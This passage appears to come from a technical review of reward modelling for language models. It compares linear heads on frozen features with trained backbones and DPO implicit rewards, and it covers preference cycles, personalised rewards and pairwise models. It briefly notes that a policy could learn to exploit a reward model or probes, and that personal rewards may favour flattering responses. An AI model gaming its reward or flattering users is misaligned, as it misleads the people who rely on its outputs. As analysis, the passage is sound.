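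The type of frozen model also matters. It can be a plain pretrained model, an instruction-tuned one (fine-tuned to answer requests) or the backbone of an existing reward model. If a linear head does well on a reward model's features, the reason may be the earlier preference training rather than pretraining.

### How much a linear head can read

Kirin's experiment gives the clearest comparison of a linear head with a nonlinear one. It used a frozen model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which is a fine-tuned version of Ouro-2.6B that had not been trained as a reward model. The probe used the model's 2,048 features and was trained on 32,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. With about 16 comparisons per weight, it could not have fit arbitrary labels. Its accuracy of 61.5% on held-out pairs is modest but real, since always picking the longer reply gave 51.8% and a regression on differences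 in length and in the size of the hidden states gave 52.9%.

The small nonlinear network's 64.9% slightly overstates the benefit of nonlinearity, because Kirin first compressed the network's inputs to 512 numbers. A linear probe on the same 512 numbers reached 62.5%, so nonlinearity added 2.3 points. A network given both replies together reached 65.6%, which is not clearly better than scoring each reply separately.

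Most of this information seems to come from pretraining. In an earlier evaluation, the linear probe reached 55.5% on the pretrained Ouro-2.6B and 56.5% on the Thinking version. Both figures are too low because the software cut off the end of long conversations, where the two replies differ, and counted the resulting identical pairs as errors. Fixing this raised the Thinking version's score by about four points. But the fault affected both models, and the one-point gap between them was too small to distinguish from chance.

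A fully trained reward model can agree with the annotators more often. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined one with 435 million parameters, trained on HH-RLHF, that agreed with them on 74% of the pairs. Kirin's linear probe achieves about half of that model's improvement over the 50% expected from guessing, and the nonlinear network achieves about 60% of it. This comparison is rough because the models differ and the 74% includes pairs that the reward model had trained on. An earlier version of the same reward model, trained only on other datasets, agreed with the annotators on 57% of pairs. So a linear head trained on suitable comparisons may do better than an entire reward model trained on unsuitable ones.

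The first version of Kirin's paper reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe and 95.2% for a nonlinear evaluator, but both tests were faulty. The probe's data contained each pair twice, as z and as −z, and a random split put negated copies of training pairs into the test set, so the test partly measured memorisation. The evaluator had learned to favour the first reply, which was the preferred one in every test pair. When Kirin reran the evaluator, its accuracy was 94.9% with the replies in the original order and 19.2% with them swapped. Averaging its scores for each pair over both orders gives an accuracy of 64.7%.

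### What training the backbone adds

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of a frozen backbone with a trained one in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They used an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and trained the backbone with LoRA. They took the training pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets, and used two other datasets as unfamiliar test data: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human judgements from MT-Bench. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly.

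| Training pairs | Backbone | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Trained | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Trained | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Trained | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |

With 50 times as many comparisons, the frozen model's accuracy on familiar data rose by 1.6 points and the trained model's by 6. If a shortage of data had been limiting the frozen model, its accuracy should have kept rising. Its early plateau is what one would expect if the reward is misspecified, so that even the best available head gets many pairs wrong.

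The paper's main text describes the frozen model's head as nonlinear, but an appendix lists linear heads for all the baselines. If the head was nonlinear, the plateau counts more strongly against linear rewards, because even a more flexible head stopped improving with more data. The frozen head may also have trained too slowly. It trained for two passes over the data at the full models' learning rate of 0.00001, while the probes in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* used rates 10 to 100 times higher and up to 600 passes. But slow training probably isn't the main explanation, because the head received 50 times as many updates on the largest dataset as on the smallest, and its accuracy hardly changed.

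On unfamiliar data, freezing helped only when comparisons were scarce. With 8,000 pairs, the frozen model was 3.7 points better on HHH-Alignment and about equal on MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the way a randomly initialised head can distort good features, an effect found earlier in computer vision. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the chosen response's embedding is −(1 − σ(gap)) · θ. θ starts out random, so the first updates push embeddings in an arbitrary direction. This widens the gaps on the training pairs but can damage features that matter for other text.

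Their remedy keeps the original output layer next to the reward head and trains both, using the loss

(1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text

where L_text rewards the model for giving the chosen responses a high probability and α is 0.01. The backbone can still adapt to preferences, but its features have to remain useful for writing text. This reward model scored 69.0%, 71.9% and 69.8% on the three datasets after 8,000 comparisons, which is better than both the frozen model and the ordinary trained one. With 400,000 comparisons it scored 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, 6.4 points above ordinary training.

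When the backbone was also trained, a nonlinear head no longer helped much. In the version with 400,000 comparisons and the text loss, a linear head averaged 71.5% on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and a nonlinear head averaged 70.8%. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the linear head scored 79.5% and the nonlinear head 77.6%. This makes sense if a trainable backbone can learn to compute nonlinear features that a weighted sum can use directly. A frozen backbone can't, which would explain why nonlinearity helped in Kirin's experiment.

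Sun and colleagues found a similar dependence on the amount and quality of data. They trained small neural networks and decision trees on the 2,048-number embeddings of Gemma 2B, a general-purpose language model, and compared them with reward models made by training GPT-2 and Gemma 2B themselves. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, but other reward models supplied the labels, with simulated error rates from about 5% to about 45%. With few or noisy labels, the small models matched or beat the trained Gemma. They matched it consistently on harmlessness, but on helpfulness the trained Gemma improved more with extra and cleaner labels and outperformed them.

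None of the small models was linear, and imitating a reward model may be easier than predicting human preferences. The experiment is therefore better evidence about when a frozen backbone is good enough than about whether those preferences are linear in its features.

In every scenario, the small models beat the reward model based on GPT-2. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) also compares against GPT-2 to defend its linear reward, reporting 66% accuracy on HH-RLHF versus 62% for a fully trained GPT-2. But GPT-2 dates from 2019 and makes a weak reward model, so beating it is little evidence that a linear head can replace training a modern backbone.

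The features learned in pretraining still matter when the backbone is trained rather than frozen. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differ systematically in their values, and traced the differences to the base models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

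### Better labels for the same features

A linear head's accuracy also depends on what it learns from. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* reports results for five linear probes on Qwen3 models with no reward-model training. Averaged over four benchmarks, they scored 64.7% with the 4-billion-parameter model and 66.0% with the 8-billion-parameter model. Reward models trained from the same two models with LoRA scored 61.3% and 62.5%.

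The probes and the reward models learned from different labels, so these results don't show that freezing beats training. The reward models learned from about 95,000 comparisons, each of which only identified the better response. The probes learned from 18,800 responses that two much stronger language models had scored from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. The probes also read six layers instead of one. A more cautious conclusion is that Qwen3's features contain a good deal of linearly readable information about quality, which ordinary comparisons may not be enough to extract.

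Preference training made the features more useful for the probes. Fitting the same probes to the LoRA-trained backbones raised the averages to 66.0% and 68.1%, gains of 1.3 and 2.1 points. On those backbones, using only the last layer lowered the averages by less than one point. Replacing the five probes with a single one, which ranks responses exactly as a linear reward would, lowered the average by 0.2 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger.

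These benchmarks mostly test whether a response is correct, safe or faithful to instructions, which may be easier to read from frozen features than personal preference. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) found that hidden states represent the correctness of a model's reasoning linearly. On 1,000 teacher-judged pairs of educational responses, the best five-probe model picked the preferred response only 64.4% of the time. That is close to Kirin's nonlinear result on HH-RLHF, although the datasets are too different to compare directly.

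### ArmoRM and its 19 scores

ArmoRM is the best-known reward model that fits linear scores to a frozen embedding. It takes the backbone of a Llama 3 8B reward model already trained on comparisons and adds 19 linear heads, each for a quality such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. A small neural network called a gate reads the prompt and decides how much weight each score should get. With weight vectors w₁, …, w₁₉ and gate values g₁(x), …, g₁₉(x), the reward is

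r(x,y) = Σₖ gₖ(x) (wₖ · φ(x,y)) = (Σₖ gₖ(x) wₖ) · φ(x,y)

For any one prompt, this is an ordinary linear reward. Its θ changes from prompt to prompt, so ArmoRM can reward length in answers to technical questions and penalise it in answers to casual ones. The 19 vectors still confine θ to a subspace of at most 19 dimensions, out of the embedding's 4,096.

On the four benchmarks in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, ArmoRM averaged 60.0%, while Skywork-Reward, a conventional reward model of the same size, averaged 64.7%. ArmoRM's results show that linear scores on frozen features can be competitive, but its features came from a reward model, so the results don't show how well features from pretraining alone would work.

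The labels are supposed to let a developer see why a response scored well, which works only if the "verbosity" score, for example, measures verbosity. An informal audit in 2026 tested this on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF. The preferred response had the higher helpfulness score in only 43% of pairs and the higher verbosity score in 39%. These figures don't establish that the scores measure the wrong things, because people can reasonably prefer a shorter answer, and when judging harmlessness they can prefer a less helpful one.

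A fairer test uses HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated each response separately on five qualities. The auditor selected pairs that differed by at least two points on one quality and by at most one point on the others. ArmoRM's verbosity score was higher for the more verbose response 95% of the time, and its complexity score was higher for the more complex one 86% of the time, though from only 35 pairs. The helpfulness score was higher for the more helpful response 67% of the time. Four scores with other labels did four or five percentage points better on the same task, but with 200 pairs that difference could be chance.

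The scores also overlap heavily. Across responses from HH-RLHF, the rank correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.94, although the 19 weight vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another. Perpendicular weights don't guarantee independent scores, because the covariance of two scores is

w₁ᵀ Cov(φ) w₂

If two features always rise and fall together, a head that uses only the first will give almost the same scores as one that uses only the second. The overlap in scores can therefore come from the embedding, and making the heads' weight vectors more different would not remove it.

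*Multi-Head ProbeRM* tested its five probes more strictly, using 200 good responses that a language model had edited to make each one worse in a single respect. Human reviewers corrected the edits. In all five cases, the score for the targeted quality fell the most. But the edits targeting clarity lowered the score for compliance with instructions by 0.86 points, almost as much as the 0.93-point drop in clarity. Someone reading those scores could easily think that a badly organised answer had also ignored the request.

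### Adding a nonlinear stage to a trained reward model

Even after preference training, the linear head may not use everything in the embedding. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, freeze a finished reward model and train a small network f(φ, r) on top. The network's output is high when r is a plausible score for a response with embedding φ, so it defines a probability distribution over scores:

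p(r | φ) ∝ exp(f(φ, r))

To score a new response, the method normally starts from the linear head's score and adjusts r by gradient ascent until f stops increasing. If that score is outside the range −2 to 2, the method starts from a random point inside the range instead.

People's comparisons don't include numerical scores, so Lochab and Zhang use the linear head's scores as training targets. They discard the pairs that the head ranks in the wrong order, about a quarter of the data, and add noise to the remaining scores. The network then learns to distinguish these scores from randomly drawn nearby values.

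On the Reward Model Benchmark, the extra stage raised pairwise accuracy from 52.1% to 58.1% for harmlessness and from 48.6% to 53.0% for helpfulness. On the harder task of picking the best of several responses, it gained 2.6 points for harmlessness and 0.3 for helpfulness. Three ways of combining several reward models all scored slightly worse on average than the original model. The new network is less than 3% of the original model's size.

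These gains suggest that the embedding contained useful information that the linear head had missed, since the new stage has no other information about the response. But the original accuracies were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so there was plenty of room to improve. It's also unclear whether nonlinearity caused the gains. The targets are linear in the embedding, so a network that fitted them perfectly would reproduce the original scores on the training data. The improvement must come from the filtering, the noise or the way the network generalises, and a linear head refitted to the filtered pairs might have captured some of it.

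### Why a linear head generalises differently from DPO

A reward model can also use DPO's implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which depends on the probability of every token in the response, whereas a linear head uses only the final embedding. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model from the same language models, using the same comparisons and Bradley-Terry loss. The implicit rewards usually ranked new responses less accurately than the linear heads did.

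An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This contradicts the popular explanation that it has a harder task than a linear head because it must learn to do both. One experiment tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the linear head, but it couldn't generate a single correct route.

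Their own explanation comes from following one step of gradient descent. With a frozen backbone, a step of size η on a training pair changes the linear reward of any other response ȳ to a prompt x̄ by

η (1 − σ(gap)) · z · φ(x̄, ȳ)

where z is the training pair's feature difference and gap is its current score gap. The exact words of the responses affect this only through their embeddings. If the backbone gives "sure" and "yes" similar embeddings, training on "yes" also raises the reward of "sure".

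The implicit reward generalises differently from the linear head. Suppose every response is one token long and only the output layer trains. A token's log-probability is its row of the output layer multiplied by the prompt's hidden state, minus a normalising term that is the same for every token. When the loss compares "yes" with "no", the normalising term cancels, so the gradient changes only the rows for those two tokens. The rows for "sure" and "never" do not change, so their implicit rewards stay equal however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on such unseen tokens is exactly 50%. They also prove that the linear head eventually gives the correct ranking for every unseen pair that the widest-margin separator of the training pairs ranks correctly.

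For longer responses, the implicit reward can move in the wrong direction. Each pair of tokens, one from the training response and one from the new response, contributes to the change with its own coefficient. Suppose the model gives "good" and "great" a probability of one half each at the same point in a sentence. The coefficient is then +0.5 when both responses contain the same word and −0.5 when they contain different ones. Raising the reward of a response with "good" can therefore lower the reward of an otherwise similar response with "great", because making one word more likely makes the other less likely.

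The proof assumes fixed hidden states and one-token responses, so it applies to a linear head on a frozen backbone but not directly to ordinary reward models. If the hidden states can change, the formula gains extra terms that depend on the network's architecture. The experiments, however, trained every parameter. In a simple one, the models learned to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement. The linear head and the implicit reward both ranked the original wording perfectly. On paraphrases, the linear head was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

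More realistic experiments used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Linear head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
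| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The linear head's advantage on changed wording fits the mechanism well, but it doesn't carry over to new subjects. After training on chat, the implicit reward was almost ten points better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues do not establish why. Every backbone was trained, so the table also doesn't show how a linear head on frozen features would have done. They did check whether the hidden states had the structure that their theorem requires. In the agreement experiment, the separator ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for plain pretrained ones. Pretraining alone was nearly enough for agreement, though agreement is a much simpler property than overall quality.

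### Using probes as the reward

As in the length example, a linear head on frozen features that ranks held-out pairs accurately may not be good at improving a model's output. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained linear heads on frozen features of models that process images and text, using altered captions to create the comparisons. Heads with higher preference accuracy weren't always better at picking the best of several captions. Retraining a head on verified outputs from the captioning policy improved its selections but lowered its benchmark accuracy.

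In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) went further and used probes on frozen activations as the reward for reinforcement learning. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Checking such claims normally requires a strong language model with web search, which is expensive to run on every response during training. They used such a model only to label examples, and trained probes on the activations of Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model, to predict the labels.

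The system uses one probe to find the factual claims in a response and another to estimate whether each claim is false. When a claim looks false, the policy keeps, retracts or corrects it, and writes an appropriate statement. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. The final reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by the original Gemma model's ratings of whether the statement is legible and on topic. Each probe-based reward costs about a ninetieth as much as the original checking method.

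During training, the reward probes read the activations of the original Gemma model as it processes the policy's text, so the policy can't raise its reward by changing the features the probes read. It could still learn to write text that the original model's features misrepresent, just as a policy can exploit a conventional reward model.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained policy making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections and retractions into the response as the model wrote it, which made later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. The total also depends on generating 32 possible interventions for each suspect claim and keeping the one that the probes score highest. When interventions were not inserted during writing, the reduction was 31%, about the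 same as the untrained model achieved when the probes monitored it and its interventions were inserted into the text.

The experiment is good evidence that a frozen model's activations can supply a useful training signal, but it doesn't test linear rewards, because all the probes use attention, which lets them weight tokens differently depending on the context. The probes also predict whether claims are true and whether corrections work, and these questions have more definite answers than which of two responses someone would prefer.

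## Whether richer features or several heads recover what is lost

If a linear reward model misranks too many responses, a developer could give it richer features, train the features along with the reward, or fit separate weights for each person. Which of these helps depends on whether the errors come from the features or from fitting a single score to everyone's choices.

### Splitting the loss in two

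Dong and colleagues separate these two sources of error exactly. Let p(y,y') be the share of annotators who prefer y to y'. A reward model's excess loss is its Bradley-Terry loss minus the unavoidable part caused by disagreement among annotators.

Suppose the embedding gives some responses the same vector. Let p_φ(y,y') be the average of p over all pairs with the same two embeddings as y and y'. Then for any reward that depends on the text only through φ,

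excess loss = E[KL(p ‖ p_φ)] + E[KL(p_φ ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y')))]

The first term, the embedding loss, measures what the embedding discards, and the second, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining preferences are from the closest ones a single score can produce. The split is exact because the reward makes the same prediction for every pair in a group, so only the group's average share affects the fit.

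In their cycle of three responses, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1), and two thirds of people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. With only the first feature, which is the same for a and c, p_φ is one half for every pair. A constant reward fits these averages perfectly, so all the excess loss is embedding loss. With both features, the embedding loss is zero, but no score can reproduce these cyclic preferences. The best reward is still constant, and all the excess loss is agreement cost.

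Two responses drawn independently are the same a third of the time, and those draws add nothing to the total, which is about 0.038 in both cases. The second feature therefore changes the explanation for the loss but not its size.

### Whether a finer embedding can do harm

Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse. They base this on a lower bound:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) · P

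Here e is the mean squared difference between p and p_φ. P is the probability that three random responses form a cycle in which every majority exceeds one half by at least δ, with each cycle weighted by the smallest p_φ(1 − p_φ) among its pairs, and ℓ is log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). As the embedding becomes finer, e never increases and a lower bound on P never decreases.

In the three-response example with δ = 1/6, the bound falls from 0.037 with one feature to 0.012 with two, although the true loss stays the same. Changes in the bound therefore do not reliably indicate changes in the loss.

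A finer embedding can't raise the lowest attainable loss if the coarse embedding can be computed from it, because every reward available with the coarse embedding is then also available with the fine one. Adding features to a linear head can't raise it either, because giving the new features zero weight recovers the old reward. Extra features can still hurt when comparisons are scarce, since there are more weights to estimate, but that problem is caused by a shortage of data, not by cycles.

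The bound also applies only to rewards whose predictions are no more lopsided than p_φ on any pair. The best reward can break this condition, which Dong and colleagues call mild. In the earlier example of majorities of 90%, 90% and 95%, the best-fitting scores predict about 98% for the pair with the 95% majority. The DPO version of the bound replaces 2e with 8e, which would put the loss in the one-feature example at 0.148 or more, about four times its true value.

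The experiments used synthetic data and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (judgements of chatbot conversations). For the synthetic data, the researchers gave each item a binary code, kept the first d bits, and fitted a separate score to each group of items that shared those bits. For the real data, they started from two small pretrained sentence encoders. As d grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate d.

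The rising agreement cost fits the theory, but a rising total needs another explanation because each longer code contains the shorter ones. Gradient descent used shrinking steps and may have stopped before reaching the best scores. The DPO experiments fixed the policy instead of training it, so its loss may not have been the lowest attainable.

The theorem also allows the head to be any function of the embedding, so it isn't specific to linear rewards. With a linear head, the agreement cost includes the errors that linearity causes as well as those that any single score would make. Since a language model almost never gives two different texts exactly the same final hidden state, the embedding loss is zero for a typical reward model, frozen or trained. Useful distinctions can still be too faint in the embedding for a head to learn, but this decomposition doesn't measure that.

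### Training the embedding together with the reward

Training the backbone lets the features adapt to preferences, and in the earlier experiments this usually improved predictions of people's choices when comparisons were plentiful. But Dong and colleagues argue that joint training does not inherently tend toward the best balance between embedding loss and agreement cost.

Their argument is about repeated rounds of training. In each round, a developer fits the embedding and reward to comparisons of the current policy's responses, then updates the policy by

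π_new(y|x) ∝ π_old(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The update changes which responses appear in the next comparisons. With the embedding held fixed, the change in the error e equals the covariance between the squared error on a pair and the factor by which the update multiplies that pair's frequency. A similar covariance gives the change in the frequency of cycles. Either covariance can be positive or negative, so neither the error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall. In a synthetic experiment with ten rounds, the total excess loss rose.

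They also show that the process can converge only when the reward is the same for all the policy's responses, and so no longer ranks them. This result depends on their update multiplying exp(r/β) by the previous policy's probabilities, whereas standard RLHF uses those of a fixed reference policy.

Suppose a prompt has two responses, the true reward gap is 1, β is 1, and the reference policy picks each response half the time. In standard RLHF, the policy picks the better response 73% of the time. Refitting the reward to new comparisons gives the same gap of 1, so the policy stays at 73% and the reward still ranks the responses. Under the other update, the probability rises from 73% to 88% to 95% and approaches 100%. After T rounds with the same reward, the policy matches what standard RLHF would produce with a KL weight of β/T, so the penalty gradually disappears.

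The result therefore gives developers reason for caution if they replace the reference policy with the latest policy after every round. It has little relevance to the usual practice of training a backbone and head together on one fixed set of comparisons, because the distribution of responses doesn't change there.

### A majority cycle among linear annotators

The cycle in the three-response example can arise from ordinary preferences. Suppose the first feature is humour and the second is detail, so a is funny, b is detailed and c is both. Three annotators with linear rewards on these features can produce the cycle.

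| Annotator's weights (humour, detail) | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 | −3 | a, b, c |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | b, c, a |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | c, a, b |

Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The same construction works for any three points that don't lie on a line, because a linear reward with two features can rank such points in any order. So even if every person's reward is exactly linear in the embedding, the group's majority preferences may not fit any reward at all.

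Cycles can't occur with only one feature, because each annotator then ranks the responses in increasing or decreasing order of that feature, and the larger group wins every vote. Adding a second feature makes cycles possible, so the warning about richer embeddings is partly right.

The average of the three weight vectors is (0, 0), and Bradley-Terry training on equal numbers of each comparison gives the same result. The learned reward therefore gives the same score to responses that every annotator ranks without ties. Its loss is log 2, or 0.693 per comparison. A model that predicted the pooled shares exactly would have a loss of 0.637, but three separate heads on the same two features could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Most of the avoidable loss here comes from ignoring who made each choice, and a measure of excess loss based on pooled shares leaves that part out.

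### Shared features and personal weights

Fitting thousands of weights for each person would take far more comparisons than most people will provide. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, reduce the number of personal weights by learning a short list of shared features first. Person h has the reward

r_h(x,y) = w_h · φ(x,y)

The developer first collects comparisons labelled with anonymous rater identities and trains φ together with a weight vector for each rater. The developer then freezes φ and fits only w_h for each new person. This second stage fits a linear reward on frozen features by logistic regression, as before, but the embedding might have 32 features instead of 4,096. At the √(d/n) rate, that would cut the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy by a factor of 128.

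To test the idea, Barreto and colleagues replaced the last layer of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with 32 outputs and trained the model on about 61,000 response pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. Each simulated rater liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length, share of adverbs and proportion of vowels. The researchers did not give the model these properties, so it had to learn useful features from the choices of 60 raters. They then adapted it to 500 new simulated users.

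| Comparisons from each new user | Accuracy on new pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8 |
| 3 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 58.9 |
| 10 | 70.5 |
| 30 | 76.6 |
| 50 | 77.7 |
| 90 | 79.0 |

An ordinary reward model that treated all the raters as one person scored 62.6%. Personal weights fitted to up to five comparisons scored lower than this shared model, but those fitted to ten scored higher, and most of the improvement came by 30. When the adapted and ordinary models were each used to select the highest-scoring response from up to 40 candidates, users preferred the adapted model's selection more often, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates.

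How the features are learned seems to matter. Refitting the last layer of the ordinary reward model to ten comparisons from each user gave 62.9%, almost no improvement. Barreto and colleagues infer that features trained on pooled choices don't capture how people differ. That is plausible, but the result could also be due to having too few comparisons, since this layer had 1,024 weights per user instead of 32.

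They also prove a bound on how far the training loss can be from the population loss. With a fixed number of raters, the bound stays above zero however many comparisons each rater makes, because the raters may not represent everyone. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a different rater. Collecting one comparison per rater can't be the best way to learn personal weights, though, since almost any features can explain a single choice.

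Two related methods differ mainly in how they find a new person's weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) selects the pairs about which the current estimate is most uncertain, and penalises the length of the weight vector. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) trains a network that estimates the weights from a few of the person's choices, without further optimisation.

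### Tests with real people

The simulated users were an easy case because their preferences were exactly linear in 13 properties of the text. In a second experiment, Barreto and colleagues used public reward models as stand-ins for users, eight on one dataset and ten on another. They kept only the pairs on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. Personal weights fitted to 50 comparisons from a model left out of training matched or beat the shared reward in most cases.

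Results for real people are less encouraging. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) fitted personal rewards on frozen features from Skywork-Reward, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Each person's weights were a shared part plus a personal deviation. On 200 users in the Community Alignment dataset, who had typically made 225 comparisons each, the fitted model was 3 percentage points more accurate than the original reward model, which scored 64%. Removing all the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

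The deviations didn't help the users with the most data either, and removing the penalty on the size of the deviations made no difference. For 60 new users, personal weights fitted to between 5 and 50 comparisons never beat the shared reward, and with 5 comparisons they were 1.2 points worse. Eldagla and colleagues also found no reliable benefit on PRISM, a dataset with over 1,000 users but far fewer comparisons from each.

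The method can find personal preferences when they are present in a suitable form. On simulated users with conflicting tastes, each user's weights were right 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a single shared reward. Adding an artificial preference signal to the PRISM embeddings raised accuracy from 54% to 83%.

So either these real users differed too little for the method to detect, or the method couldn't capture their differences with personal linear weights on these features. The second possibility matters because Skywork-Reward learned its features from pooled comparisons, like the ordinary reward model in the Gemma experiment. The results are good evidence against adding personal heads to an existing reward model, but they don't test features trained to distinguish people from the start.

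Eldagla and colleagues also weaken the evidence for an earlier method, *LoRe* (2025), which uses a shared set of reward functions and gives each person nonnegative weights that sum to one. Because the weights can't be negative, LoRe can represent someone who dislikes a quality that others like only if one of the shared functions penalises that quality. On Community Alignment, LoRe ranked 99.5% of the training pairs correctly but only 61% of new ones, fewer than the original reward model. Eldagla and colleagues report that a preprocessing bug had affected LoRe's higher published accuracies.

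### When one policy has to serve everyone

Personal rewards are most useful when each person can receive different responses. Many decisions can't be personal, such as how a model behaves by default towards new users or how it responds to dangerous requests. Barreto and colleagues point out that if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a model that doesn't distinguish between the two groups must either disappoint the same 49% every time or disappoint everyone about half the time.

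A developer who knows everyone's weights still has to decide how to combine them. Averaging gives more influence to people who choose more consistently, because their fitted weight vectors are longer, but these people may not care more. The developer also has to decide what counts as a good compromise. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both have the same average value, but someone who wants to avoid leaving people badly off would choose the first.

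Comparisons can supply some of the information needed for such a choice. In linear models of the population, a single comparison from each annotator isn't enough to tell whether everyone is indifferent between two responses or half strongly prefer one and half the other. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. This is a reason to record which comparisons came from the same person, even if the final model won't be personalised.

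Personalisation also carries risks, because a reward fitted to one person's choices may favour responses that flatter them or repeat what they already believe. Barreto and colleagues suggest using personal rewards only to choose among responses from a model that is already accurate and ethical, so that the rewards mostly affect things like style.

### Scoring pairs directly

The last remedy is a pairwise preference model, which scores two responses together instead of scoring each one separately. Given the score s(y,y'), it predicts that y is preferred to y' with probability σ(s(y,y')). Swapping the responses must reverse the sign of s, but the scores around a loop, such as s(a,b), s(b,c) and s(c,a), need not add up to zero.

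*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) represents each response as a vector and computes s from the two vectors with a skew-symmetric matrix, which guarantees that s changes sign when the responses are swapped. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes this construction as a way to represent cyclic preferences. In two dimensions, for example, s can be u₁v₂ − u₂v₁ for vectors u and v. Three vectors of length about 0.89, spaced 120 degrees apart, then reproduce all three two-thirds majorities exactly.

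Even without a cycle, a pairwise model can match probabilities that a scalar reward can't. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits any set of pairwise scores into differences between item scores and a cyclic remainder. A scalar reward can't represent the remainder, which can be nonzero even when the majorities form a consistent ranking, as with majorities of 90%, 90% and 95%.

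One drawback is that training usually becomes harder. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that if a model learns a parameter vector for each item and can represent a cycle, its log-likelihood isn't concave. Suppose it were concave and the model predicted a majority for a over b, b over c, and c over a. Averaging the three comparisons gives a comparison in which both items have the mean of the three vectors. Concavity implies that the predicted probability of the first item winning is more than one half, but it must be exactly one half because the two items are identical.

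Frozen features avoid this problem because the item vectors are fixed. If s(y,y') = φ(y)ᵀAφ(y') and only the skew-symmetric matrix A is trained, the score is linear in the entries of A, and training is logistic regression again. With a constant feature added to the embedding, this model includes every linear reward and can also fit the cycle among a, b and c, using three weights. For a 4,096-dimensional embedding, however, A has about 8.4 million free entries, so the model would need either far more comparisons than a linear head does or strong limits on its complexity.

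Makhijani and Ugander propose a model that resembles the three annotators. It gives each item three scores, compares two items on each score with some noise, and picks the item that wins on at least two. The model can represent any pairwise probabilities among three items.

Policy training also changes, because there is no longer a reward to maximise. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time against those of any other policy. In the three-response cycle, that policy picks each response a third of the time. Bradley-Terry training on equally frequent comparisons gives all three responses the same reward, which leaves the reference policy unchanged even if it almost always writes response a. Finding the Nash policy means training against an opponent, typically earlier versions of the policy itself.

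Halpern and colleagues report that no other method does substantially better than this approach on the worst-case ratio between the best possible average reward and the average reward the policy achieves. This result assumes that each annotator makes one comparison and follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own rewards between 0 and 1. Adding a near-copy of a response can still change the policy's probabilities, however similar the two are.

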